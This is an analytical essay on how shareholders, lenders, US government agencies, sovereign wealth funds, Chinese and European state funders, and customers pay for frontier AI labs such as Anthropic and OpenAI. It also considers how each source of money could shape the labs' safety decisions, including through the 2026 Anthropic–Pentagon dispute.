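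But the same calculation can favor caution. Shareholders would gain on balance from the month of testing if it cut the chance of a company-destroying accident by more than 1.2 percentage points. A lab worth $1.5 trillion has far more to lose than one near bankruptcy. In the simple model of a lab's incentives, a high valuation raises L, the loss the lab itself would bear.

Even a shareholder who plans to sell next year should care about a later accident, because a buyer who sees the danger will pay less for the shares. This is probably the best argument that markets can reward patience, but it holds only if buyers can tell a careful lab from a careless one. Anthropic reports its sales every quarter, but the published breakdowns of its costs don't show what it spends on safety. If a manager cuts testing to release a model sooner, investors may therefore see higher sales without seeing the drop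 in safety spending.

The prospectus warned buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Investors still pushed the shares to $97.17 by the close of the first day of trading, 17 percent above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some buyers may have thought the warning was a formality, and others may have thought that a lab willing to give it was a safer investment. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the industry expected the listing to show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. The share price alone can't show this, because it also reflects everything else investors know about the company.

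Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the wish to attract shareholders had already changed how the lab talks. Its actions may not have changed, since lawyers write prospectuses largely to protect a company from lawsuits.

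Anthropic also told buyers that its founders would control a majority of the votes on most matters, which blocks the hostile takeover in Hart and Zingales's argument. Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, treated governance as one factor in Anthropic's price. They scored Anthropic's governance 8.0 but thought the details could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5.

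Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still put pressure on a lab by selling their shares, even if none of them complains about safety testing. If selling lowers the share price, the lab must give up more of the company to raise the same amount next time. Anthropic pays its staff mostly in shares, so a lower price also cuts the pay of the people who build and test its models, and some of them might leave.

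Many public shareholders also own the rest of the market. AI stocks make up about 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. Someone who owns the whole index would lose money if one lab's accident damaged other companies, so they should want that lab to take more care than its own profits would justify. But they would also lose money if the entire AI industry slowed down. The November 5 fall suggests that investors currently worry a good deal about a slowdown.

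### The growing role of debt

Shareholders paid for most of the early AI boom, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*, but the largest companies have since turned to several kinds of borrowing.

The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds (loans that investors can trade) in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It also equals about 40 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on long-lived assets this year, although the Bank may be counting a slightly different group of companies. In an earlier report quoted by Newswav, the Bank expected large technology firms to fund about half of their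 AI infrastructure spending with outside money, mostly debt.

Private credit comes from investment funds that lend directly to companies. The public usually learns less about these loans than about bonds, because the lender and borrower can keep the terms to themselves.

A project vehicle is a separate company that borrows to buy chips or build a data center, then repays the loan from the rent. If the tenant stops paying, the lenders can take the equipment, but they usually have no claim on the companies behind the project unless one has given a guarantee, as Broadcom has for Anthropic's chip leases.

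These arrangements can hide who would bear a loss. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread. The Bank's warning is about financial stability, but a credit crisis could also affect safety. A lab that suddenly couldn't borrow would have to reduce spending, and research that brings in no sales that year would be easy to cut.

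### Why a lender wants something different

A lender's return is fixed, and shareholders keep whatever is left. If the company fails, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and lenders bear the rest of the loss. The two groups can therefore disagree about how much risk the company should take.

Suppose a lab owes $100 billion and has a new model ready. If it releases the model now, it has a 75 percent chance of being worth $200 billion and a 25 percent chance of an accident that leaves it worth nothing. If it tests the model first, it will lose some customers but will certainly be worth $160 billion.

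| Choice | Average value of the lab | Lenders' average share | Shareholders' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 150 | 75 | **75** |
| Test first | **160** | **100** | 60 |

*Invented figures, in billions of dollars. Bold marks the better choice in each column.*

Testing makes the lab worth $10 billion more on average, but shareholders gain $15 billion from releasing now, at the expense of lenders, who lose $25 billion. If the lab had no debt, its shareholders would own the full $160 billion and would choose to test. Debt can thus make shareholders more reckless even though lenders prefer caution. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this conflict in their 1976 paper *Theory of the Firm*.

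Lenders know about the problem and often write limits on risky behavior into their contracts or charge more interest. They could in principle require a lab to finish certain tests before a release. But a lender needs to protect only its own loan, and the table in the example doesn't include harm to the public.

Many AI lenders have little reason to examine the models. Someone who buys an Amazon bond relies on cash from Amazon's whole business. A lender to a project vehicle may be able to lease the chips to another lab if the first one fails, unless it failed because of an accident that also reduced demand for AI in general. Lenders also want their payments on time, so a nervous lender could push a lab to release a model and start selling it.

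Anthropic's own debt is small, at $6.2 billion, less than half a percent of its valuation at the offer price. Its lenders would probably get their money back unless the company lost almost everything. The $900 billion of computing commitments matters much more. To the extent that Anthropic can't cancel them, these commitments create the same conflict as ordinary debt, although the lab will receive computing in return. Shareholders would keep the gains from a gamble but share the losses with suppliers and their lenders.

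Convertible notes, like those Amazon bought from Anthropic, fall between debt and equity. Their holders can claim repayment if the lab struggles or take shares if it does well, so they have less reason than an ordinary lender to object to a risky release.

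## The case that military and civilian agencies pay

Some people think the state, above all its armed forces, is the most important payer for frontier AI, and that funding rounds hide this. The US government paid for much of the research behind modern computing during the Cold War. On this view, it still supports AI companies through contracts, secret budgets, tax breaks and public land. Investors accept huge losses partly because they expect the government to keep buying, and perhaps to rescue a company the military can't do without.

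The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that public money paid for the riskiest early work behind many successful products. In *America Inc.?* (2014), the political scientist Linda Weiss gave the national security agencies much of the credit for US leadership in technology. Both books predate the current labs, and recent writers tend to claim less. Chatham House, a British research institute, says AI companies and the military are growing closer, and cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion in contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. But it says private companies now drive frontier innovation, while armed forces struggle to make full use of it.

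The $53 billion is weak evidence about frontier AI. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period, and the sum is about 7 percent of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 alone.

### Ceilings and obligations

The Pentagon's best-known payments to frontier labs date from 2025. In June it announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for office work and combat. In July its AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling, so the four labs could receive up to $800 million in total.

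An agreement's ceiling is the most an agency may spend under it, and an obligation is the money the agency has legally committed so far. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the ceiling. The contract database HigherGov shows the same starting sum for Anthropic, $1,999,998. The labs would receive the full amounts only if the Pentagon exercised all its options.

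By the end of March 2026, nine months into OpenAI's agreement, the total obligated was still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the agreement's recorded potential value by one dollar.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $2 million equals about 16 minutes of revenue, and the full $200 million about 26 hours. If the Pentagon paid all four labs their full ceilings over two years, it would spend $400 million a year, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent in 2025.

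US Cyber Command also obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025, according to HigherGov. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network. That deal could be worth far more than the prototype work, but when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it, he described principles and safeguards rather than the price.

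Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, announced a deal for all three branches to get Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six weeks later, it announced that xAI would charge 42 cents per agency for its Grok models. At those prices the labs were subsidizing the government, presumably hoping that officials would come to rely on their products. These offers have begun to expire, and in September 2026 GSA announced discounted prices for ChatGPT that depend on how much agencies use it.

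Direct contracts don't include all the money agencies spend on frontier AI, because agencies often use a model through another company. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

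That means at least $2 billion, or about 6 percent of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year. However, the estimate appears to include private business that the military doesn't pay for, such as a defense contractor using Claude to design airliners. Anthropic was also trying to persuade a court that it faced serious harm, which gave it a reason to estimate high.

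### How much more could the government spend?

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mentioned AI in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of the $91.8 billion.

The obligated money comes to about $2.8 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much every day and a half in 2026. Much of the obligated money goes to established contractors rather than labs. The count could be too low because it leaves out contracts that don't mention AI, or too high because some contracts may mention it only in passing.

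Military budgets indicate how much agency spending on frontier AI could grow. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, with about 70 percent of it for aerial drones. If frontier labs received a tenth of the whole request, they would get $1.3 billion, about 3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent in 2025. But federal AI spending is growing quickly. The annual obligations that Denford and colleagues counted were roughly seven times those in their previous study. Another sevenfold increase would bring them to about $20 billion a year, enough to matter a great deal to a lab that won a large share.

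### Civilian programs and indirect support

The largest civilian effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The department then signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A lab probably gains more from access to the department's scientists and data than from any payment.

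Some of the department's national laboratories already used commercial models. In 2025 OpenAI listed Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which all do nuclear weapons research, among the places where it was deploying its models. The department's nuclear security agency was also funding work that used Anthropic's models when it ordered that work to stop in March 2026.

Tax rules are probably worth more to the industry than all these contracts. A 2025 law lets a company deduct the full price of new equipment in the year it buys it. On $100 of chips, at the 21 percent federal rate, the company saves $21 of tax at once. Without the rule, it might save $4.20 a year for five years, which at 8 percent interest is worth about $18 today, so the rule is worth about $3 per $100 spent. If half of the $740 billion that the four big companies plan to spend in 2026 qualified, they would gain about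 $11 billion.

The tax savings go first to companies with taxable profits, such as Amazon and Microsoft. An unprofitable lab has no tax to save yet, although it may pay lower rent if its landlord passes on some of the benefit. Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax.

Land and loans are harder to value. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centers and power plants. It also lent $1 billion to Constellation, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island to sell power to Microsoft. If Constellation repays the loan, it will have cost taxpayers only the difference between the government's interest rate and the rate a bank would have charged.

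| Item | Amount per year ($bn) | Share of the four companies' 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with four labs, at their ceilings | 0.4 | 0.05% |
| All federal contracts that mention AI, obligated | 2.8 | 0.4% |
| Immediate tax deduction, if half the spending qualifies | about 11 | 1.4% |
| *Planned capital expenditure of four companies* | *up to 740* | *100%* |

*Rough figures. The second row may include some of the first.*

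Secret contracts can't be paying for most of the boom. Covering even a tenth of the $740 billion would take $74 billion a year, and the US government requested about $100 billion for its entire intelligence budget in fiscal 2025, including staff and satellites. Secret contracts could still be important to a single lab.

### Who owns the computers

Ownership of AI computers is a separate way to check who pays. The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments and universities kept building, but the capacity of public clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. The private share has probably risen since, given how much the cloud companies are spending in 2026.

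These figures come from an incomplete list. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that coverage varies by company, sector and hardware type, though it considers the overall distribution representative. Owners also aren't always users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems can be used remotely, for example through cloud services, so an agency may rent private machines. But treating the remaining fifth as the state's share of frontier AI would overstate its role, because many public machines serve scientists who are not training frontier models.

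The US government's direct payments are probably under 1 percent of what the leading US labs and their suppliers spend. Including sales through contractors and the effect of tax rules might bring its share to a few percent, so the view that the government is the hidden payer is wrong about current funding.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can have power over a company even if it pays the company little. It can ban a product, threaten the companies that use it, block exports or refuse a permit. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test yet of how far that power goes.

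US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for them, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement and had given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

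In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

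The Pentagon also had serious arguments. Voters can hold an elected government, but not a supplier, accountable for how it fights, and the law already limits what the government may do. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception, which could lead to deaths in combat. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection.

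On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential rather than as a danger.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and many other agencies began to stop using its products. On the night of Trump's order, Altman announced OpenAI's classified deal. He said it was consistent with OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called the deal's safeguards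 "safety theater".

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing the government. The law the government had invoked concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, but by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, and no one disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The court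 also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. It noted that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was considering the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

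In September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is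 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was close to finishing removing Claude from classified work. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

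Anthropic told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. Investors were worried too. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and its valuation more than doubled between February and May, despite fears of a collapse. The company therefore did not depend on the Pentagon's business and could keep its two restrictions. A lab that earned a third of its income from the military might have dropped them.

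But Anthropic was in more danger than the sales figures suggest. Hegseth's first order would have stopped every military contractor from doing any business with it. Anthropic relies for compute on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute within months. The government would have been its pivotal funder while providing almost none of its money. This did not happen, largely because of the court's injunction.

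The government still wanted Anthropic's products, and a good enough product gives a lab some leverage of its own. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports that month, which the court cited, said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### The June export-control order

In June 2026 the government used a different power, export controls. These require a company to get a license before it supplies certain technology to foreigners, sometimes even to foreigners inside the US. They were designed for things like weapons parts and advanced chips. An AI model sold over the internet has users in many countries, and a lab can't easily tell which of its users in the US are foreign citizens. A license requirement can therefore force the lab to withdraw the model from everyone.

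On June 12 the Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The standoff ended on June 30, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), and the models returned the next day. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the US now has a licensing system in practice, even though a June executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

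The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for restricting its models, and the Commerce Department then made it withdraw two of them. The government can therefore push a lab either to allow wider use of its models or to delay them. It may be especially good at securing delay, because when a rule binds every lab, none has to fear losing customers to a rival while it waits. Commerce's June order lacked that advantage because it named only Anthropic. It also gave officials who were still fighting the company in court a way to hurt its sales, whatever their reasons for using it.

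The state's influence is therefore much larger than its share of the funding, though it has limits. Within five months, officials cut a leading lab out of military work, threatened its supply of compute and took its best models off the market for almost three weeks, but they still did not get the contract terms they wanted.

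## The case that sovereign wealth funds and state investors pay

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Some people think these funds are the pivotal funders of frontier AI, because few other investors can put billions of dollars into a private company at once. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) lists 109 of them with combined assets of $15.1 trillion, so they could invest $100 billion in AI with less than 1 percent of those assets. The university's researchers write that the largest rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "no longer close without sovereign capital".

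The optimistic version of this view is that a state fund can wait decades for a return and has little reason to hurry a lab, because it has no clients who can demand their money back at short notice. The other version is that the money gives foreign governments influence. Javier Capapé, who edited the IE University report, told George that governments increasingly use these funds "to deploy national strategies". A government that helps fund a lab may want chips, data centers or political favors in return.

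### Leading, joining and paying

The investor that leads a round usually negotiates the price and terms, and those that join accept them. Outsiders cannot tell from either role how much an investor paid. IE University found 23 deals between July 2024 and December 2025 in which two or more state funds invested together. Both funds' payments were public in only one of those deals, the purchase of a stake in a German power grid.

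| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Joined $6.6bn round, 2024; joined $6.6bn share purchase, 2025; co-led $122bn round, 2026 | Joined $65bn round, 2026 | Joined $6bn round, 2024 |
| GIC (Singapore) | – | Joined $13bn round, 2025; co-led $30bn and $65bn rounds, 2026 | – |
| Temasek (Singapore) | – | Joined $65bn round, 2026 | – |
| Qatar Investment Authority | – | Joined $13bn round, 2025 | Joined $6bn round, 2024 |
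| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | – | – | Paid $3bn, 2026 |

*Amounts are for whole deals, except HUMAIN's. The list is probably incomplete, so a dash does not rule out a stake.*

MGX is an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund and the technology group G42 set up in 2024. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, but must have supplied less than 10 percent of the money, because investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in only $12 billion in total.

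In its May 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) named four leaders, six co-leaders (including GIC), 18 other significant investors (including MGX and Temasek) and three memory-chip makers. If these 31 investors had contributed equally to the $50 billion that did not come from cloud companies, the three state funds would have paid about $4.8 billion, or 7 percent of the round. The real figure could be higher because leaders often pay more than other investors.

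Some purchases don't fund the lab. In 2025 MGX bought existing OpenAI shares, so the money went to the sellers. In 2024 a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, and Anthropic received none of the money.

Even the lists of who took part are incomplete. IE University names GIC and Qatar's fund as the state investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round, but *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), an annual review by the funds' own association, IFSWF, also includes a Kazakh state fund.

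### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

EY's *Sovereign wealth funds power the VC investment wave in GenAI* says in its summary that these funds invested $46 billion in AI ventures in the first eight months of 2025, but later describes that figure as the total value of deals in which the funds "were involved". The regional PitchBook figures in Zabelin's *Sovereign AI* (2025), which cover rounds that a government or state fund had joined by mid-August, add up to $46.3 billion, so EY's number probably comes from the same data. SoftBank's $40 billion deal with OpenAI probably makes up most of the total, and would count in full even if state funds supplied very little of the money.

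The other common figure is $66 billion for the whole year. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) takes it from Global SWF, a data firm that tries to count what the investors themselves paid. But the firm also counts public pension funds (Reuters, 2026), and the $66 billion covers "digitalisation" as well as AI.

AI itself received much less. Global SWF (2026) says state-owned investors put $21 billion into it over six years. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* reports that they put another $107.6 billion into the wider digital sector, including data centers. AI therefore received about a sixth of the combined sum. At that share, it would have received $11 billion of the $66 billion invested in 2025. The actual figure may be higher, since AI's share has probably grown, but it can't exceed the six-year total of $21 billion.

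| Source | Period | Total ($bn) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | First eight months of 2025 | 46 | Full value of AI startup deals that state funds joined |
| Global SWF | 2025 | 66 | State investors' own spending on AI and digital business |
| Global SWF | 2020–2025 | 21 | State investors' own spending on AI alone |
| IFSWF | 2025 | 18 | Sovereign funds' disclosed direct investments in digital companies, data centers and hardware |

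The largest figure involves the same confusion. George reports that state funds' "total spending" rose to $404 billion in 18 months. IE University explains in a footnote that this figure generally counts the full value of each transaction, including other investors' money. It also covers every industry, and one video game company accounts for $55 billion of it.

If state investors did put about $11 billion into AI in 2025, that equals a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent that year, although some of it went to other companies, and about 3 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on long-lived assets. State funds also invest through venture and private equity funds that rarely disclose their investors, so their real share is probably somewhat larger.

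### Could the labs have managed without this money?

State funds' presence in almost every large round doesn't show that they were pivotal, since other investors might have taken their place.

Anthropic almost certainly could have replaced its sovereign investors in 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the buyers in the private sale that accompanied the offering, and none is a sovereign fund.

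State money was more likely to be pivotal in 2024 and 2025, when the labs were smaller and could not raise money on the public stock market. It may still be pivotal for some data centers. MGX committed $7 billion in January 2025 to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. According to the CFA Institute, MGX, Kuwait's fund and Temasek also back a partnership that is buying control of Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

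Some evidence suggests that these investors are patient. GIC bought into Anthropic in three successive rounds, and CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC will keep its stake now that the shares trade publicly.

A sovereign fund can hold its old shares for decades and still stop buying new ones, and a lab that loses money needs new investment. According to IFSWF, digital companies received 20 percent of sovereign funds' disclosed direct investment in 2021, 7 percent in 2024 and 14 percent in 2025. IFSWF attributes the fall to rising interest rates. The share going to data centers and hardware stayed between 10 and 15 percent. A lab that relied on state funds could therefore have run short of money in 2023 or 2024 for reasons unrelated to its own work.

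### Amodei's memo

In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money, according to CNBC reporting cited by The American Bazaar. In July 2025 WIRED obtained an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Amodei admitted that taking investment from Gulf states would probably "enrich dictators". He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He mainly argued that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier. He thought the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and planned to offer purely financial stakes that would give investors little leverage, according to Particle News' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite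 Ethical Concerns*. If Anthropic fell behind, it would also have less influence over how other labs and governments treat safety.

The obvious objection is that Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Every lab can also say it must take the money because its rivals will, so this reasoning would justify taking money from almost any investor. Even a purely financial stake can bring influence, and Amodei conceded in the memo that an investor who might invest in a lab's next round has some soft power over it.

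Anthropic probably needed the money less than Amodei feared in July 2025. Without the $13 billion round that Qatar's fund joined two months later, it would still have had well over $100 billion in October 2026. But Amodei couldn't have known that at the time, and the round's success may have helped attract later investors.

### What Gulf states want in return

Gulf governments mainly seem to want chips and data centers at home. Zabelin describes an "implicit understanding" in which allied countries fund US companies and use their technology in exchange for access to the best of it.

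The UAE is the clearest example. In 2025 the US agreed to let it import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, worth $15 billion to $20 billion at the prices Zabelin uses. About a fifth of the chips would go to G42, which is also helping to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and others. Abu Dhabi has a stake in OpenAI through MGX, which G42 co-founded, and hosts some of OpenAI's compute, though no published contract makes either arrangement depend on the other.

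Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund created HUMAIN in 2025 to build data centers and AI models. IE University reports that HUMAIN has partnerships worth about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and the chip maker AMD. In November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, and three months later HUMAIN announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. This sequence is consistent with a trade of capital for compute.

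US law limits how much formal influence these investors can buy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of a US business. If the business has sensitive technology or data, the committee can also review a minority stake that comes with a board seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions. It can demand changes, and the president can block the deal. In 2023, according to press reports, US officials made the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip startup.

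A small stake with none of those rights mostly escapes review, which gives state funds a reason to accept the kind of stake Amodei had in mind. But review can't stop a fund from hinting that it will invest more if a lab builds a data center in its country.

A large Gulf data center could affect safety even if the investor never mentions the subject. Local security services might be able to reach the machines that store a lab's models, and a lab with billions of dollars of computing in one country would have reason to avoid offending that country's government. So far, there is no public evidence that a sovereign fund has asked a frontier lab to delay, speed up or restrict a model, or that a lab has changed a safety decision to please one.

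### How China pays for its labs

In China, the state, large technology companies and stock markets all fund AI labs. The central government's largest AI-related fund is for chips. It raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Zabelin. A newer national fund for young AI companies has 60 billion yuan ($8.3 billion), and cities have their own funds.

State-backed investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Z.ai in March 2025 alone. Alibaba and Tencent are also shareholders, and the lab raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. At its early 2025 spending rate of about $52 million a month, the cities' money would have lasted less than five months and the listing money less than eleven.

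Alibaba funds its own lab, which makes the Qwen models. The company plans to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.5 billion) on AI infrastructure and data centers over three years. That averages about $17.5 billion a year, twice the entire national fund for young AI companies, although much of the equipment will serve Alibaba's cloud customers.

Local governments may have been pivotal for Z.ai before it could sell shares to the public, but they probably never were for Qwen. The Chinese state has power over both labs regardless of its investments, because companies must pass a government security review before they offer a chatbot to the public. That makes it hard to tell whether state shareholders have any separate effect on safety, and there is no public evidence that they do.

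### Europe's public computing centers

The European Union plans to help its labs mostly by providing compute. In 2025 it planned 13 "AI factories", which give researchers and startups access to supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories", according to EY. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That is less than a fifth of what Amazon plans to spend on long-lived assets in 2026.

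Some European governments also buy shares. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has backed more than 150 AI companies, including Mistral, since 2015, but IFSWF describes the bank's typical investment as small.

A public computing center could make safety testing a condition of access, which a commercial cloud company has less reason to do. That condition would matter most to a lab that couldn't afford to rent the same compute elsewhere. The gigafactories are still at the planning stage, so there is no evidence yet on whether their owners would require testing.

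## The case that customers pay

Customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That was 96 percent of the $34.5 billion it cost to run the company, according to figures in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). People who think customers are now the main payers argue that a lab that depends on sales has to build what buyers want, and that buyers want safety. No business wants a model that leaks its data or deletes its files, they argue, so a careful lab should win sales and its rivals should have to match it.

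Anthropic's founders call this a "race to the top". A common example is the safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards a lab promises to have ready for them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits the theory, but customers may have had little influence on these decisions, because the British government had asked the leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

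### How much of the bill customers cover

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The second quarter of 2026 was its best so far relative to costs. It took in about $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Tully calculates that each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025.

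That quarter's $974 million operating profit was Anthropic's only one in the last seven quarters. The company lost money again in the third quarter, mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than renting years ahead.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash during the first half of the year, but this figure slightly overstates how well the business is doing. The company attributed the improvement partly to the timing of customers' payments and its own bills (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

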